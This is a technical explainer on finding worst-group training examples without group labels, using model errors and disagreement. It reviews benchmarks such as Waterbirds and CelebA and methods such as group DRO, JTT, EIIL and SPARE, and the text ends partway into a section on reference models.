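# Finding worst-group training examples without group labels, from model errors and model disagreement

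## What is a worst group, and why look for one without labels?

A classifier learns from labelled examples to assign labels to new ones. Training data often contain spurious correlations, which are regularities that predict the label but have nothing to do with the task. If most photographs of camels show desert, a classifier can do well by recognizing sand, but it will then fail on a camel standing in grass. Research on classifiers that stay accurate when such a correlation fails is called group robustness. The most effective methods require group labels that record whether each example follows the correlation or breaks it, and these labels are usually missing. Since about 2020, researchers have therefore tried to infer them from the behaviour of models, chiefly from the training examples that a first model gets wrong and those on which two models disagree.

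### Waterbirds and its four groups

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the dataset that most researchers in this area try first. They cut birds out of one collection of photographs and pasted them onto landscapes from another. The task is to tell waterbirds (gulls, pelicans, mallards) from landbirds. In the training set, they put 95% of the waterbirds against an ocean or lake background and 95% of the landbirds against a forest.

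The resulting dataset, Waterbirds, has 4,795 training images. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023) lists 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 56 waterbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water. The introduction to *Discovering Environments with XRM* (Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2023) assigns these shares to the wrong groups, with waterbirds on water as the largest group and landbirds on water as the smallest. Sagawa and colleagues, who made the dataset, give waterbirds on land as the smallest group.

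The background is the *spurious attribute*, which predicts the label in the training data but is irrelevant to the task. A *group* consists of all examples that share a class label and a value of the spurious attribute, so two kinds of bird and two backgrounds make four groups. The bird's shape is a *core feature*, one that determines the label in every group. In a *minority group*, the usual link between attribute and label does not hold, as with waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. A rule that used only the background would be right on 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, or 95.0%, and wrong on all 240 images in the two minority groups.

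Neural networks do better than that rule, though they also rely partly on the background. *Standard training*, also called empirical risk minimization (ERM), minimizes the average loss over all training examples, where the loss is a number that grows as the model's prediction departs from the recorded label. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) reports the test accuracy of such a model for each group: 99.3% for landbirds on land, 96.3% for waterbirds on water, 73.3% for landbirds on water and 72.6% for waterbirds on land. Weighted by the groups' shares of the training data, as is customary for Waterbirds, these figures average 97.3%. If the model misclassified every waterbird on land, that average would fall by less than one point. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, and with that mix the model averages about 86%.

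The *worst group* is the group on which a given model is least accurate, and the model's accuracy on that group is its *worst-group accuracy*, here 72.6%. Both depend on the model as well as the dataset. The gap in accuracy between the two minority groups is equivalent to fewer than five of the 642 test images of waterbirds on land, so a second training run could easily change which of the two is worse.

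### Three more benchmarks

CelebA has 162,770 training photographs of celebrities' faces. The classifier must decide whether the person has blond hair, and gender is the spurious attribute. The smallest group, blond men, has 1,387 images.

MultiNLI has 206,175 training pairs of sentences. The classifier must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). The spurious attribute is a negation word such as "never" in the second sentence, because 76% of the pairs with such a word are contradictions. The smallest group is the 1,521 entailment pairs with a negation word.

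CivilComments has 269,038 training comments from online articles, and the task is to classify each one as toxic or not. The spurious attribute is whether a comment mentions a demographic identity, such as a gender, religion or race. In the version with four groups, the smallest group is the 12,731 toxic comments that mention no identity.

The table shows training counts from LaBonte and colleagues and test accuracy after standard training from Liu and colleagues, who did not measure accuracy on these four groups for CivilComments.

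| Benchmark | Group | Training examples | Share | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | landbird, land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 99.3% |
| | landbird, water | 184 | 3.8% | 73.3% |
| | waterbird, land | 56 | 1.2% | 72.6% |
| | waterbird, water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 96.3% |
| CelebA | not blond, woman | 71,629 | 44.0% | 95.1% |
| | not blond, man | 66,874 | 41.1% | 99.3% |
| | blond, woman | 22,880 | 14.1% | 89.1% |
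| | blond, man | 1,387 | 0.9% | 47.2% |
| MultiNLI | contradiction, no negation | 57,498 | 27.9% | 77.0% |
| | contradiction, negation | 11,158 | 5.4% | 94.5% |
| | entailment, no negation | 67,376 | 32.7% | 86.1% |
| | entailment, negation | 1,521 | 0.7% | 80.4% |
| | neutral, no negation | 66,630 | 32.3% | 81.8% |
| | neutral, negation | 1,992 | 1.0% | 67.9% |
| CivilComments | non-toxic, no identity | 148,186 | 55.1% | – |
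| | non-toxic, identity | 90,337 | 33.6% | – |
| | toxic, no identity | 12,731 | 4.7% | – |
| | toxic, identity | 17,784 | 6.6% | – |

The worst group is not always the smallest. On MultiNLI, the model does worst on neutral pairs with a negation, although entailments with a negation are rarer. A group called a "minority" can even be the largest in the data. In CelebA, 98% of the men are not blond, but neither are 76% of the women, so the correlation between gender and hair color runs mostly in one direction. Liu and colleagues count non-blond women as a minority group because they break the link between women and blond hair, although they are the largest group in the dataset.

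*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) scores models on a second version of CivilComments, which pairs each of eight identities with each of the two labels to give 16 groups. The groups overlap because a comment can mention several identities, and a comment that mentions none belongs to no group. The smallest group, toxic comments that mention religions other than Christianity and Islam, has 520 of the 133,782 test comments. Standard training reached 92.2% accuracy on average and 56.0% on the worst group. Much of that gap comes from the rarity of toxic comments overall. Sampling toxic and non-toxic comments equally often was alone enough to raise worst-group accuracy to 69.2%.

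### What known groups make possible

With a group label on every training example, one can change what training aims at. For a model with parameters $\theta$, loss $\ell$ and $n$ training examples $(x_i, y_i)$, standard training solves

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i).$$

Group distributionally robust optimization, or *group DRO*, the method of Sagawa and colleagues, solves

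$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i:\, g_i = g} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i),$$

where $g_i$ is the group of example $i$ and $n_g$ the size of group $g$. The 56 waterbirds on land now matter as much as the 3,498 landbirds on land whenever the model does worse on them. In practice the algorithm keeps a weight for each group. At every step it draws an example, raises the weight of that example's group by a factor that grows exponentially with the loss, rescales the weights to sum to one, and updates the model in proportion to the group's weight.

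Group DRO fails if the network is large enough to memorize its training data, because every group's training loss, including the worst group's, is then close to zero and there is almost nothing left to minimize. With ordinary settings, group DRO reached 41.1% worst-group test accuracy on CelebA, the same as standard training. Sagawa and colleagues then prevented the networks from memorizing by penalizing large parameters more heavily than usual, by a factor of a thousand on CelebA and ten thousand on Waterbirds. Group DRO then reached 86.7% on CelebA and 84.6% on Waterbirds, while standard training with the same penalties reached 37.8% and 21.3%. After further tuning, group DRO reached 91.4% on Waterbirds, 88.9% on CelebA and 77.7% on MultiNLI, and later papers use these numbers as their target.

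Simpler methods that use the same labels do almost as well. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) discarded training examples at random until every group was as small as the smallest. On Waterbirds this leaves 224 of 4,795 images, and standard training on such subsets still gave 89.1% accuracy on the worst group.

*Last-layer retraining* needs even fewer labels. Most of a neural network's layers turn the input into a list of numbers, its features, and a final linear layer predicts the label from a weighted sum of these features. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) describes *deep feature reweighting* (DFR), which trains the whole network in the standard way and then replaces the final layer. DFR builds a balanced set from held-out data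 with group labels by keeping all of the smallest group and an equally large random sample of each other group. It fits the new layer to this set by logistic regression, with a penalty that drives many weights to zero, and averages the result over ten random samples. On Waterbirds, the smallest validation groups have 133 images each, so a balanced set holds only 532. DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA.

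Such a small repair can work because the model has already learned the core feature during standard training. When Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the backgrounds of the test images with plain grey, the worst-group accuracy of a model trained on ordinary Waterbirds rose from 73.8% to 93.7% without retraining. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) reports that applying DFR gave 91.1% after standard training and 90% after group DRO. Most of group DRO's advantage on Waterbirds therefore comes from how the last layer weighs the features.

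That conclusion does not extend to every dataset. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found that rebalancing the last layer added 8.1 points on average where the data contained spurious correlations, and nothing where some attribute values were simply rare. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) found that networks sometimes discard key attributes before the last layer, and that using features from all layers improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

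The figures for group DRO and DFR so far come from ResNet-50 and BERT, which date from the 2010s. In 2022, Izmailov and colleagues reached 97% on Waterbirds and 92% on CelebA by using DFR with a newer image network, ConvNeXt. On CivilComments, a gap of ten points between two papers may come only from how they define the groups. Kirichenko and colleagues report 70.1% for DFR and 69.9% for group DRO on the 16 overlapping groups, while LaBonte and colleagues report 78.8% and 80.4% for the same methods on the four-group version.

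### Why the labels are usually missing

The plainest reason to look for a worst group without labels is that group labels are expensive to collect. For CivilComments, several crowdworkers had to read each comment and mark every identity it mentioned. Koh and colleagues use 450,000 comments, but the original release contains roughly 1.5 million more training comments that have a toxicity label and no identity labels. Privacy is another obstacle. LaBonte and colleagues point out that an organization may be unable or unwilling to record somebody's religion or sexual orientation.

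The hardest case is when nobody knows which attribute to record. Izmailov and colleagues describe a collection of chest X-rays for detecting a collapsed lung. Most of the positive images also show a chest drain, a tube used to treat the condition, so a classifier can score well by identifying patients already being treated. The training data have no labels for drains, so the team could not run group DRO on them. Pezeshki and colleagues argue that different models rely on different misleading correlations, and that some of these patterns may be invisible to people. If they are right, even a careful, well-funded annotator could label the wrong attribute.

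Group labels that only partly match the true groups can still improve worst-group accuracy. In a further experiment on CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues withheld gender and gave group DRO a related attribute, whether the person wears lipstick, along with four irrelevant ones such as eyeglasses. Worst-group accuracy over the true groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the correct attribute and 37.8% for standard training. The substitute kept most of the benefit, which is encouraging for methods that build one from a model's errors. But human annotators provided the lipstick labels, and a model's errors may match the groups less well.

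### Where labels enter, and how to grade a guess

A method "without group labels" may still use some. Group DRO uses group labels on the training data to determine which losses to average together. Labels on the validation data, which researchers hold back from training, let them choose settings by worst-group accuracy, and most methods that guess the training groups still depend on this. Labels on the test data are used only for scoring, but every method needs them there because worst-group accuracy is undefined until the groups are specified. Yang and colleagues therefore distinguish three settings: labels on both training and validation data, on validation data only, and on neither. DFR uses validation labels both to fit the last layer and to tune it.

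The Waterbirds validation set, like the test set, shows each kind of bird equally often on land and on water, so it provides some information about the groups even without group labels. LaBonte and colleagues note that a method that trains on this validation set can gain even if it never explicitly balances the groups. Sagawa and colleagues warn that validation data in a real application would probably be as skewed as the training data.

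Researchers who have group labels for the training data can also use them to check a method's guesses. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 training images show camels on grass, and that a method flags 50 images as probable members of a minority group. Fifteen of the 50 are labeled as camels on grass.

- *Precision* is the share of the flagged set that belongs to the group: 15/50, or 30%.
- *Recall* is the share of the group that the method flagged: 15/20, or 75%.
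- *Enrichment* is precision divided by the group's share of the data: 30% / 2%, or 15. Camels on grass are 15 times as common among the flagged images as in the whole set.

Each number is misleading on its own. A method that flagged all 1,000 images would have perfect recall but an enrichment of 1, no better than chance. A method that flagged only one image, a camel on grass, would have perfect precision and an enrichment of 50, but a recall of 5%. An enrichment of 50 is the highest possible here, because precision cannot exceed 100% and the group makes up 2% of the data. The maximum is higher for smaller groups. In Waterbirds, it is about 86 for waterbirds on land and 1.4 for landbirds on land.

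## Why do a model's mistakes point to minority examples?

Neural networks tend to learn easy patterns before hard ones. Early in training on Waterbirds, a network may be able to tell water from forest but not waterbirds from landbirds. Such a network classifies a waterbird correctly on water but incorrectly on land, so its errors are mostly images that break the correlation between bird type and background.

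### Simplicity bias

Researchers call this preference for easy regularities *simplicity bias*. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an extreme case that Shah and colleagues constructed in 2020. Each training example joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph, with a 0 and a car in one class and a 1 and a truck in the other. Either half was enough for perfect accuracy, yet the networks' predictions depended entirely on the digit. Swapping the photograph for another did not change the predictions, and larger networks and ensembles behaved the same way.

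Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, watched the same preference develop during training. They added an artificial shortcut to MultiNLI by attaching a number to the second sentence in 30% of the pairs. In one version, the number encoded the correct label in 90% of those pairs and a wrong label in the rest. They fine-tuned the language model BERT on this data and tested it on two sets, one where the number was always right and one where it was always wrong. Within the first 10,000 training steps, accuracy reached 100% on the first set and fell almost to 0% on the second. The two sets differed only in the number, so the difficulty of the sentences cannot explain the gap.

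A theoretical result gives a condition for when the shortcut comes first. Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, analyzed a network with two layers and treated each input as the sum of a core feature $v_c$, a spurious feature $v_s$ and noise. During the first training steps such a network behaves almost like a linear model. The contribution of each feature to the output then grows in proportion to

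$$\underbrace{n_c\,\|v_c\|^2}_{\text{core}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \underbrace{(n_{c,s}-n_{c',s})\,\|v_s\|^2}_{\text{spurious}},$$

where $n_c$ is the number of examples in class $c$, $n_{c,s}$ the number of those that have the spurious feature, and $n_{c',s}$ the number of examples in the other class that have it too.

Waterbirds has 1,113 training images of waterbirds. Water appears behind 1,057 of them and behind 184 landbirds, a difference of 873. By this formula, the model learns the water faster than the waterbird's shape only if the water's squared strength is at least 1.27 times the shape's. The shortcut must therefore be both frequent and more prominent than the core feature. For two classes of equal size, the condition becomes $(2r-1)\|v_s\|^2 > \|v_c\|^2$, where $r$ is the share of examples in which the shortcut holds. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided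 Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves a theorem with a condition of the same form.

Whether a network relies on a shortcut also depends on the amount of data. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) models a network as a compressor that uses a fixed number of bits to describe its rule and more bits for every label the rule predicts badly. A shortcut takes fewer bits to describe but leaves more labels to correct. Suppose a rule based on the core feature takes 10,000 more bits to describe than the shortcut but saves a tenth of a bit per example. The core rule gives a smaller total only with more than 100,000 examples, so with fewer the compressor uses the shortcut. In tests with colored digits, the features that networks relied on changed with dataset size much as the theory predicted.

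The training algorithm can also change the order in which a model learns features. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates a network from small random batches of data, with a newer optimizer called Muon. It uses images of digits with an extra pixel that serves as a shortcut. When the pixel was faint, SGD favored the digit and could outperform Muon. When the pixel was bright, SGD relied on it, while Muon learned both features at the same time. The mistakes of a model trained with Muon might therefore be less useful for finding minority examples, although the paper did not test this directly.

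It is still unclear why networks have this bias. *Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training dynamics, cites evidence that networks learn the average of each class first, then how pairs of inputs vary together, and later more complicated statistics. It also raises the possibility that networks favor frequent patterns, and that simple patterns happen to be common in the data people collect. Either account would explain why networks learn a common, prominent background first.

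### The share of errors that come from minority groups

Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, use Bayes' rule to calculate how many of a model's errors should be minority examples. They assume two classes and a spurious attribute with two values. The attribute points to the correct class in a share $r$ of the examples, and the remaining $1-r$ are minority examples. The model predicts the other class from the one the attribute suggests with probability $\varepsilon$, and otherwise follows the attribute.

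For a majority example, departing from the attribute is a mistake, so the model errs with probability $\varepsilon$. For a minority example, following the attribute is the mistake, so the model errs with probability $1-\varepsilon$. Majority errors therefore make up $\varepsilon r$ of the whole dataset and minority errors $(1-\varepsilon)(1-r)$. Dividing the second quantity by the total gives

$$P(\text{minority}\mid\text{error})=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)(1-r)}{\varepsilon r+(1-\varepsilon)(1-r)}.$$

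Suppose the shortcut holds in 95% of 10,000 examples and the model departs from it 2% of the time. The model then gets 190 of the 9,500 majority examples wrong and 490 of the 500 minority examples wrong. Minority examples account for 490 of the 680 errors, or 72%, an enrichment of about 14 over their 5% share of the data.

The share falls quickly as the model departs from the shortcut more often:

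| Departure rate $\varepsilon$ | Minority share of errors, $r=0.95$ |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 1% | 84% |
| 2% | 72% |
| 5% | 50% |
| 10% | 32% |
| 20% | 17% |
| 50% | 5% |

Half the errors are minority examples when $\varepsilon = 1-r$, which means that the model departs from the shortcut as often as the shortcut fails. At a departure rate of 50%, the errors are no more informative than a random sample. Majority examples dilute the errors because there are so many of them. At a departure rate of 10%, the errors still include 450 minority examples, 90% of the total, but they also include 950 majority examples. The dilution is worse when the minority is rarer. If the shortcut holds in 99.5% of cases, a departure rate of 2% leaves a minority share of only 20%.

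The derivation assumes the same departure rate in every group, but in real networks the rate differs between groups. Liu and colleagues' fully trained Waterbirds model misclassified about 27% of minority test images and, weighted by the training proportions, 1.4% of majority ones, and no single $\varepsilon$ fits both numbers. With these separate error rates, Bayes' rule gives a minority share of about 50% among the model's errors on a dataset with the training proportions. So even though the model has largely learned to recognize birds, its errors on new images would still be ten times as rich in minority examples as the data.

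Errors on majority examples also follow patterns. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) argues that networks can perform worse on one group than another because the first group's examples are more complex, even when the groups are equally large and the data contain no obvious shortcut. An error is direct evidence that an example was hard for the model, possibly because it is complex, belongs to a minority group, or has a wrong label.

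### Forgettable examples and shallow models

Researchers in language processing used this signal before it became common in work on images. Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples*, looked for *forgettable* examples, which a network either classifies correctly and later gets wrong, or never classifies correctly. They trained a small network that treats each sentence as an unordered bag of words, and checked every example after each of five epochs (passes through the training data). Of the 392,703 training pairs in their version of MultiNLI, 63,390 were forgettable.

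In the whole training set, 31.5% of contradictions contained a word from a short list such as "not" or "never", compared with 10.4% of other pairs. Among the forgettable pairs, the figures were 9.9% and 11.5%, so the spurious correlation had slightly reversed. The team then fine-tuned BERT on all the data and again on the forgettable pairs alone. This raised accuracy from 62.9% to 70.5% on HANS, a test set of sentence pairs that share most of their words but often differ in meaning. Using the same number of random pairs for the second round gave only 63.6%. Using BERT's own forgettable pairs instead of those from a weaker network gave 68.9%, which suggests that a weaker network can be better at detecting minority examples.

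Utama and colleagues built their detector by training a copy of the main model on a small random subset for several epochs, then applying it to the remaining examples. An early checkpoint from ordinary training also followed the shortcut, but it typically gave its chosen label a probability of only about 0.4, compared with 0.33 for a uniform guess among three labels. The copy was more confident, so its probabilities separated the examples better. One version of their method multiplies each example's loss by $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the copy gives the correct label. An example with $p=0.9$ therefore keeps 10% of its weight, and one with $p=0.05$ keeps 95%. Accuracy on HANS rose from 61.5% to 68.6%, close to the 69.2% from a detector that researchers had designed around the known shortcut.

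### Just Train Twice

Just Train Twice (JTT), the 2021 method of Liu and colleagues, replaces these scores with a plain list of errors. It has four steps:

1. Train a reference model in the standard way, but stop after $T$ epochs.
2. Run it on the training data and collect the *error set* $E$, which contains every example it misclassifies.
3. Build a new training set that includes each example in $E$ $\lambda$ times and every other example once.
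4. Train a second model on this set in the standard way, and deploy that one.

The second model minimizes

$$\lambda\sum_{(x,y)\in E}\ell(\theta;x,y)\;+\sum_{(x,y)\notin E}\ell(\theta;x,y).$$

With $\lambda=1$ this is ordinary training. A larger $\lambda$ raises the training loss of a solution based on the shortcut, because the examples that contradict the shortcut appear more times. The repetition also makes training slow. On Waterbirds, Garg and colleagues found that JTT with $\lambda=50$ took 567 minutes on a single H100 processor, while the six other methods they timed took 14 to 113 minutes.

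The method depends heavily on $T$. If training stops too soon, the model still misclassifies many ordinary majority examples, which corresponds to a large $\varepsilon$ in the formula. If it continues too long, a large network memorizes the minority examples too, and the error set shrinks towards nothing. On Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues varied $T$ from 20 to 100 epochs and found that the final model did well with $T$ between 40 and 60 and worse outside that range. They chose $T$ by worst-group accuracy on validation data with group labels.

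The right value of $T$ does not carry over between training setups. Other researchers who used the same kind of network on Waterbirds stopped their reference models after one or two epochs. A low learning rate or a strong penalty on large parameters slows memorization, and Liu and colleagues tuned both together with $T$. The right stopping point depends on how far the model has moved past the shortcut, which the number of epochs measures only roughly.

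JTT reached 86.7% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 81.1% on CelebA, compared with 72.6% and 47.2% for standard training. Across four datasets, it closed 75% of the gap between standard training and group DRO.

### Recomputing the errors during training

JTT computes its error set once. An older approach chooses the hardest examples afresh at every step. It minimizes the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), which is the average loss over the fraction $\alpha$ of examples with the highest loss:

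$$\min_\theta\;\max_{q}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i\,\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)\quad\text{with}\quad \sum_i q_i=1,\;\; 0\le q_i\le\frac{1}{\alpha n}.$$

The inner maximum gives the largest permitted weight to the examples with the highest loss and none to the rest. This method, CVaR DRO, is appealing because it guarantees that no group's average loss exceeds the quantity being minimized, whatever the groups are, as long as $\alpha$ is no larger than the smallest group's share of the data.

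In practice the guarantee helped little. Liu and colleagues measured worst-group accuracies of 75.9% on Waterbirds and 64.4% on CelebA, well below those of JTT. The best $\alpha$ on Waterbirds was 0.2, which covers 959 of the 4,795 images. Only 240 images belong to minority groups, so at least three quarters of the emphasized images came from majority groups. With the best $\alpha$ on CelebA, the number of selected images almost exactly equaled the number of blond men, but the selection included only 13% of the blond men.

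To test whether constant updating was the cause, Liu and colleagues made JTT resemble CVaR DRO. They trained the reference model for 50 epochs on Waterbirds as usual, then regularly replaced the error set with the second model's current errors. They retuned the settings for each interval between replacements.

| Error set recomputed | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| every 10 epochs | 89.2% | 77.1% |
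| every 20 epochs | 86.3% | 72.1% |
| every 30 epochs | 91.4% | 86.8% |
| every 50 epochs | 93.1% | 88.6% |
| never (JTT) | 93.3% | 86.7% |

Updating the set every 10 or 20 epochs lowered performance by about 10 to 15 points, but updating it every 30 made no difference and every 50 gave the best result. Performance also did not improve steadily with the interval, since 10 epochs did better than 20. These results support a narrower claim than the one Liu and colleagues make, which is that keeping the set fixed appears to be critical, at least on this dataset.

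Liu and colleagues left the reason open, but the Bayes calculation suggests one. The reference model's errors are informative because it follows the shortcut, whereas the second model learns from repeated minority examples to follow it less. As $\varepsilon$ rises, ordinary hard examples replace minority examples in the error set. The second model may then start relying more on the shortcut again, until the minority examples return to the set. Liu and colleagues did observe CVaR DRO on Waterbirds alternating between emphasising the worst group and emphasising the others.

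### EIIL: a partition that breaks invariance

Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, arrived at nearly the same set from a different idea. Their method, EIIL, comes from research on invariant learning, which assumes that the data come from several *environments*, such as different hospitals. A model's output is invariant if it means the same thing in each of them. For a model with output $\Phi(x)$ and environments $e_1$ and $e_2$, this requires

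$$\mathbb{E}[y\mid\Phi(x)=h,\,e_1]=\mathbb{E}[y\mid\Phi(x)=h,\,e_2]\quad\text{for every } h.$$

Usually the environments are known and the task is to find an invariant model. EIIL instead starts with a fixed reference model and searches for the division of the training data into two environments that most strongly violates the equation.

A reference model might use only the background and predict "waterbird" whenever it detects water. If the images whose background matches the bird go in one environment and the rest go in another, that prediction is always right in the first and always wrong in the second. Creager and colleagues prove that, for a model that uses only the spurious feature, no other division produces a larger violation of invariance. The second environment contains both minority groups.

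EIIL finds the division by gradient ascent. Each training example receives a number $q_i$ between 0 and 1, its probability of belonging to the first environment. EIIL multiplies all the model's outputs by a factor $w$ and computes how quickly the loss in each environment changes as $w$ moves away from 1. A high rate means that the outputs are badly scaled for that environment. EIIL adjusts the $q_i$ to make these rates as large as possible.

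For two classes, a short calculation shows what the search is looking for. Let $\Phi(x_i)$ be the model's score for example $i$, positive if it predicts class 1, and let $\hat y_i$ be the corresponding probability. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the example contributes

$$g_i=(\hat y_i-y_i)\,\Phi(x_i).$$

This number is negative when the model is right and positive when it is wrong. EIIL maximizes $\left|\sum_i q_i g_i\right|+\left|\sum_i (1-q_i)g_i\right|$, up to a constant factor. Positive and negative terms in the same sum cancel, so the best division puts every correctly classified example in one environment and every error in the other. At its optimum, EIIL therefore recovers the error set of JTT. Creager and colleagues note the same equivalence for a simplified version of their search, which consistently split the CivilComments data by the reference model's errors. The main difference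 is that EIIL then passes its two environments to group DRO or to an invariant learner, while JTT repeats the examples in its error set.

On Waterbirds, EIIL raised worst-group accuracy from 60.3% to 78.7%, while group DRO with the true groups reached 84.6%. The reference model trained for one epoch, and longer training gave worse results. Creager and colleagues suspect that the network focuses on the background early in training and that the differences between groups fade later.

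A second experiment varied what the reference model learned. The task was to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, with color as the shortcut. The researchers flipped 25% of the labels at random, so shape predicted the recorded label 75% of the time and color 85%. A model trained the standard way relied on color, and its accuracy fell to 13.8% on a test set where color usually predicted the wrong label. EIIL reached 68.4%, compared with 65.5% for an invariant learner that used the dataset's own environments. But when the researchers flipped fewer than 10% of the labels, shape became the better predictor. The reference model then learned shape, its errors were no longer related to color, and EIIL failed. A hand-written reference model that used only color worked well at every noise level.

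On CivilComments, EIIL improved worst-group accuracy from 61.6% to 67.0%, but this result does not show whether errors can locate groups. The team's tuning selected a reference model that gave the same answer for every comment. Its errors were therefore all the comments of one class, and the inferred environments were the toxic and the non-toxic comments. The gain came from balancing the classes, which earlier work had already shown to help on this dataset.

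### SPARE: clustering the first outputs

An error set contains only the examples a model misclassifies. It leaves out a waterbird on land that the model barely gets right, even if the model's output for that image differs a lot from its output for other waterbirds. SPARE ("separate early and resample"), by Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues, uses the model's outputs instead of its errors. Their analysis implies that, in the first training steps, the shortcut pushes the outputs of majority examples towards the correct label and those of minority examples away from it. The separation grows with the strength of the spurious feature and with the difference in size between the groups. If the groups are similar in size, noise can hide the separation.

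SPARE trains a network for one or two epochs and then clusters its outputs within each class. It chooses the number of clusters by silhouette score, which measures how much closer each point is to its own cluster than to the nearest other one. Training then continues on random batches, drawing each example with probability proportional to $(1/m)^\lambda$, where $m$ is the size of its cluster. The exponent $\lambda$ depends on how clearly the clusters separate. If a class splits into clusters of 90 and 10 examples, each cluster supplies half of the examples drawn from that class when $\lambda=1$, and the small cluster supplies 90% when $\lambda=2$.

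Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues found that SPARE reached 91.6% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 90.3% on CelebA, while JTT reached 83.1% and 81.5%. The difference was larger on UrbanCars, which has two shortcuts, the background and an object beside the car. SPARE reached 76.9% on this dataset and JTT reached 55.8%. The researchers attribute this to JTT flagging fewer images, which must then be repeated many times, amplifying any other correlation they contain.

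For these benchmarks, the team used validation group labels to choose between the first and second epochs. They also tried SPARE on a subset of ImageNet with no known shortcut and no group labels, and inspected the clusters by eye at epochs 2, 4, 6 and 8. At epoch 8, one cluster of insect images showed green leaves, and the network misclassified many frogs as insects. The clusters appeared later than on Waterbirds because this network started from random parameters, whereas the Waterbirds network was pretrained on other images.

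Early clustering has a weakness if the network learns the spurious feature late. Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*, built two versions of a dataset with four classes and 16 groups. Networks learned the spurious feature quickly in the version where it varied little, and slowly, though still before the core feature, in the version where it varied more. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

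| Method | Fast shortcut | Slow shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 21.9% | 29.3% |
| JTT | 63.5% | 55.8% |
| SPARE | 66.3% | 62.2% |
| EIIL | 64.4% | 65.9% |
| Balancing the true groups | 64.4% | 69.9% |

With the fast shortcut, all three methods did about as well as balancing the true groups. With the slow one, JTT fell 14 points behind, SPARE 8 and EIIL 4. Joshi and colleagues conclude that inferring groups becomes harder when the model learns the shortcut later. The evidence for this is clear for JTT and SPARE, but EIIL's accuracy did not drop. It fell behind only because balancing the true groups worked better with the slow shortcut.

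### Neural classification trees: repeating the split

Garg and colleagues divide the data by errors more than once, and keep the division as part of the finished model. Their neural classification tree starts with one node per class, numbered from 0. After each round of training, an example at node $\ell$ moves to

$$\ell_{\text{new}}=2\ell+d,$$

where $d=0$ if the network predicted the example's node correctly and $d=1$ if it did not. Every node thus splits into an easy child with an even number and a hard child with an odd one.

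Landbirds start at node 0 and waterbirds at node 1. Easy landbirds, which the first model classifies correctly, stay at node 0. Hard landbirds, such as one on water that the model mistakes for a waterbird, move to node 1, which now stands for hard landbirds only. Easy and hard waterbirds move to nodes 2 and 3. The network then trains to predict these four nodes, and a further round can split them into eight. In that round, a landbird can count as hard even if the network predicts the right class, because it predicted the wrong landbird node. A new image gets the class of its highest-scoring node. Later rounds subdivide the first error set instead of replacing it, so they keep the information from the early model, unlike the version of JTT that recomputed its errors.

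The first round lasts only one to three epochs. On Waterbirds it lasted one, after which worst-group accuracy was 18.6%, far below the level after full standard training. The network therefore got most of its worst group wrong, as the Bayes calculation requires. The finished trees reached 88.0% on Waterbirds and 86.1% on CelebA without group labels for training or validation. On CelebA, a third round of splitting lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.1% to 82.0%.

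CelebA also shows a limit of the simple formula. A rule that predicts blond hair for women and other hair colors for men would be right for only 55% of the training images, so a network would gain little from it. Accordingly, the tree sent 73% of blond men to a hard node of their class but only 29% of non-blond women, although both groups break the rule. The errors reflected what the network found difficult, which did not match the definition of a minority group.

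Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their method fails to isolate a minority whose features are easy to learn. One of their datasets comes close to this case. The task was again to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, but the training data contained only 5% of the usual number of 8s. The 8s were rare but not especially hard to recognize, so the first model classified many of them correctly and sent them to the easy node. The finished tree reached 93.7% worst-group accuracy, compared with 93.9% for standard training.

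## How is the reference model kept from learning the minority examples?

A reference model that trains for too long fits the minority examples too, leaving no errors in its error set. JTT therefore has to stop training its first model within a narrow window. Pezeshki and colleagues report that an earlier error-based method reached 79% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds when its first stage was stopped at the best time, and 68% without early stopping.

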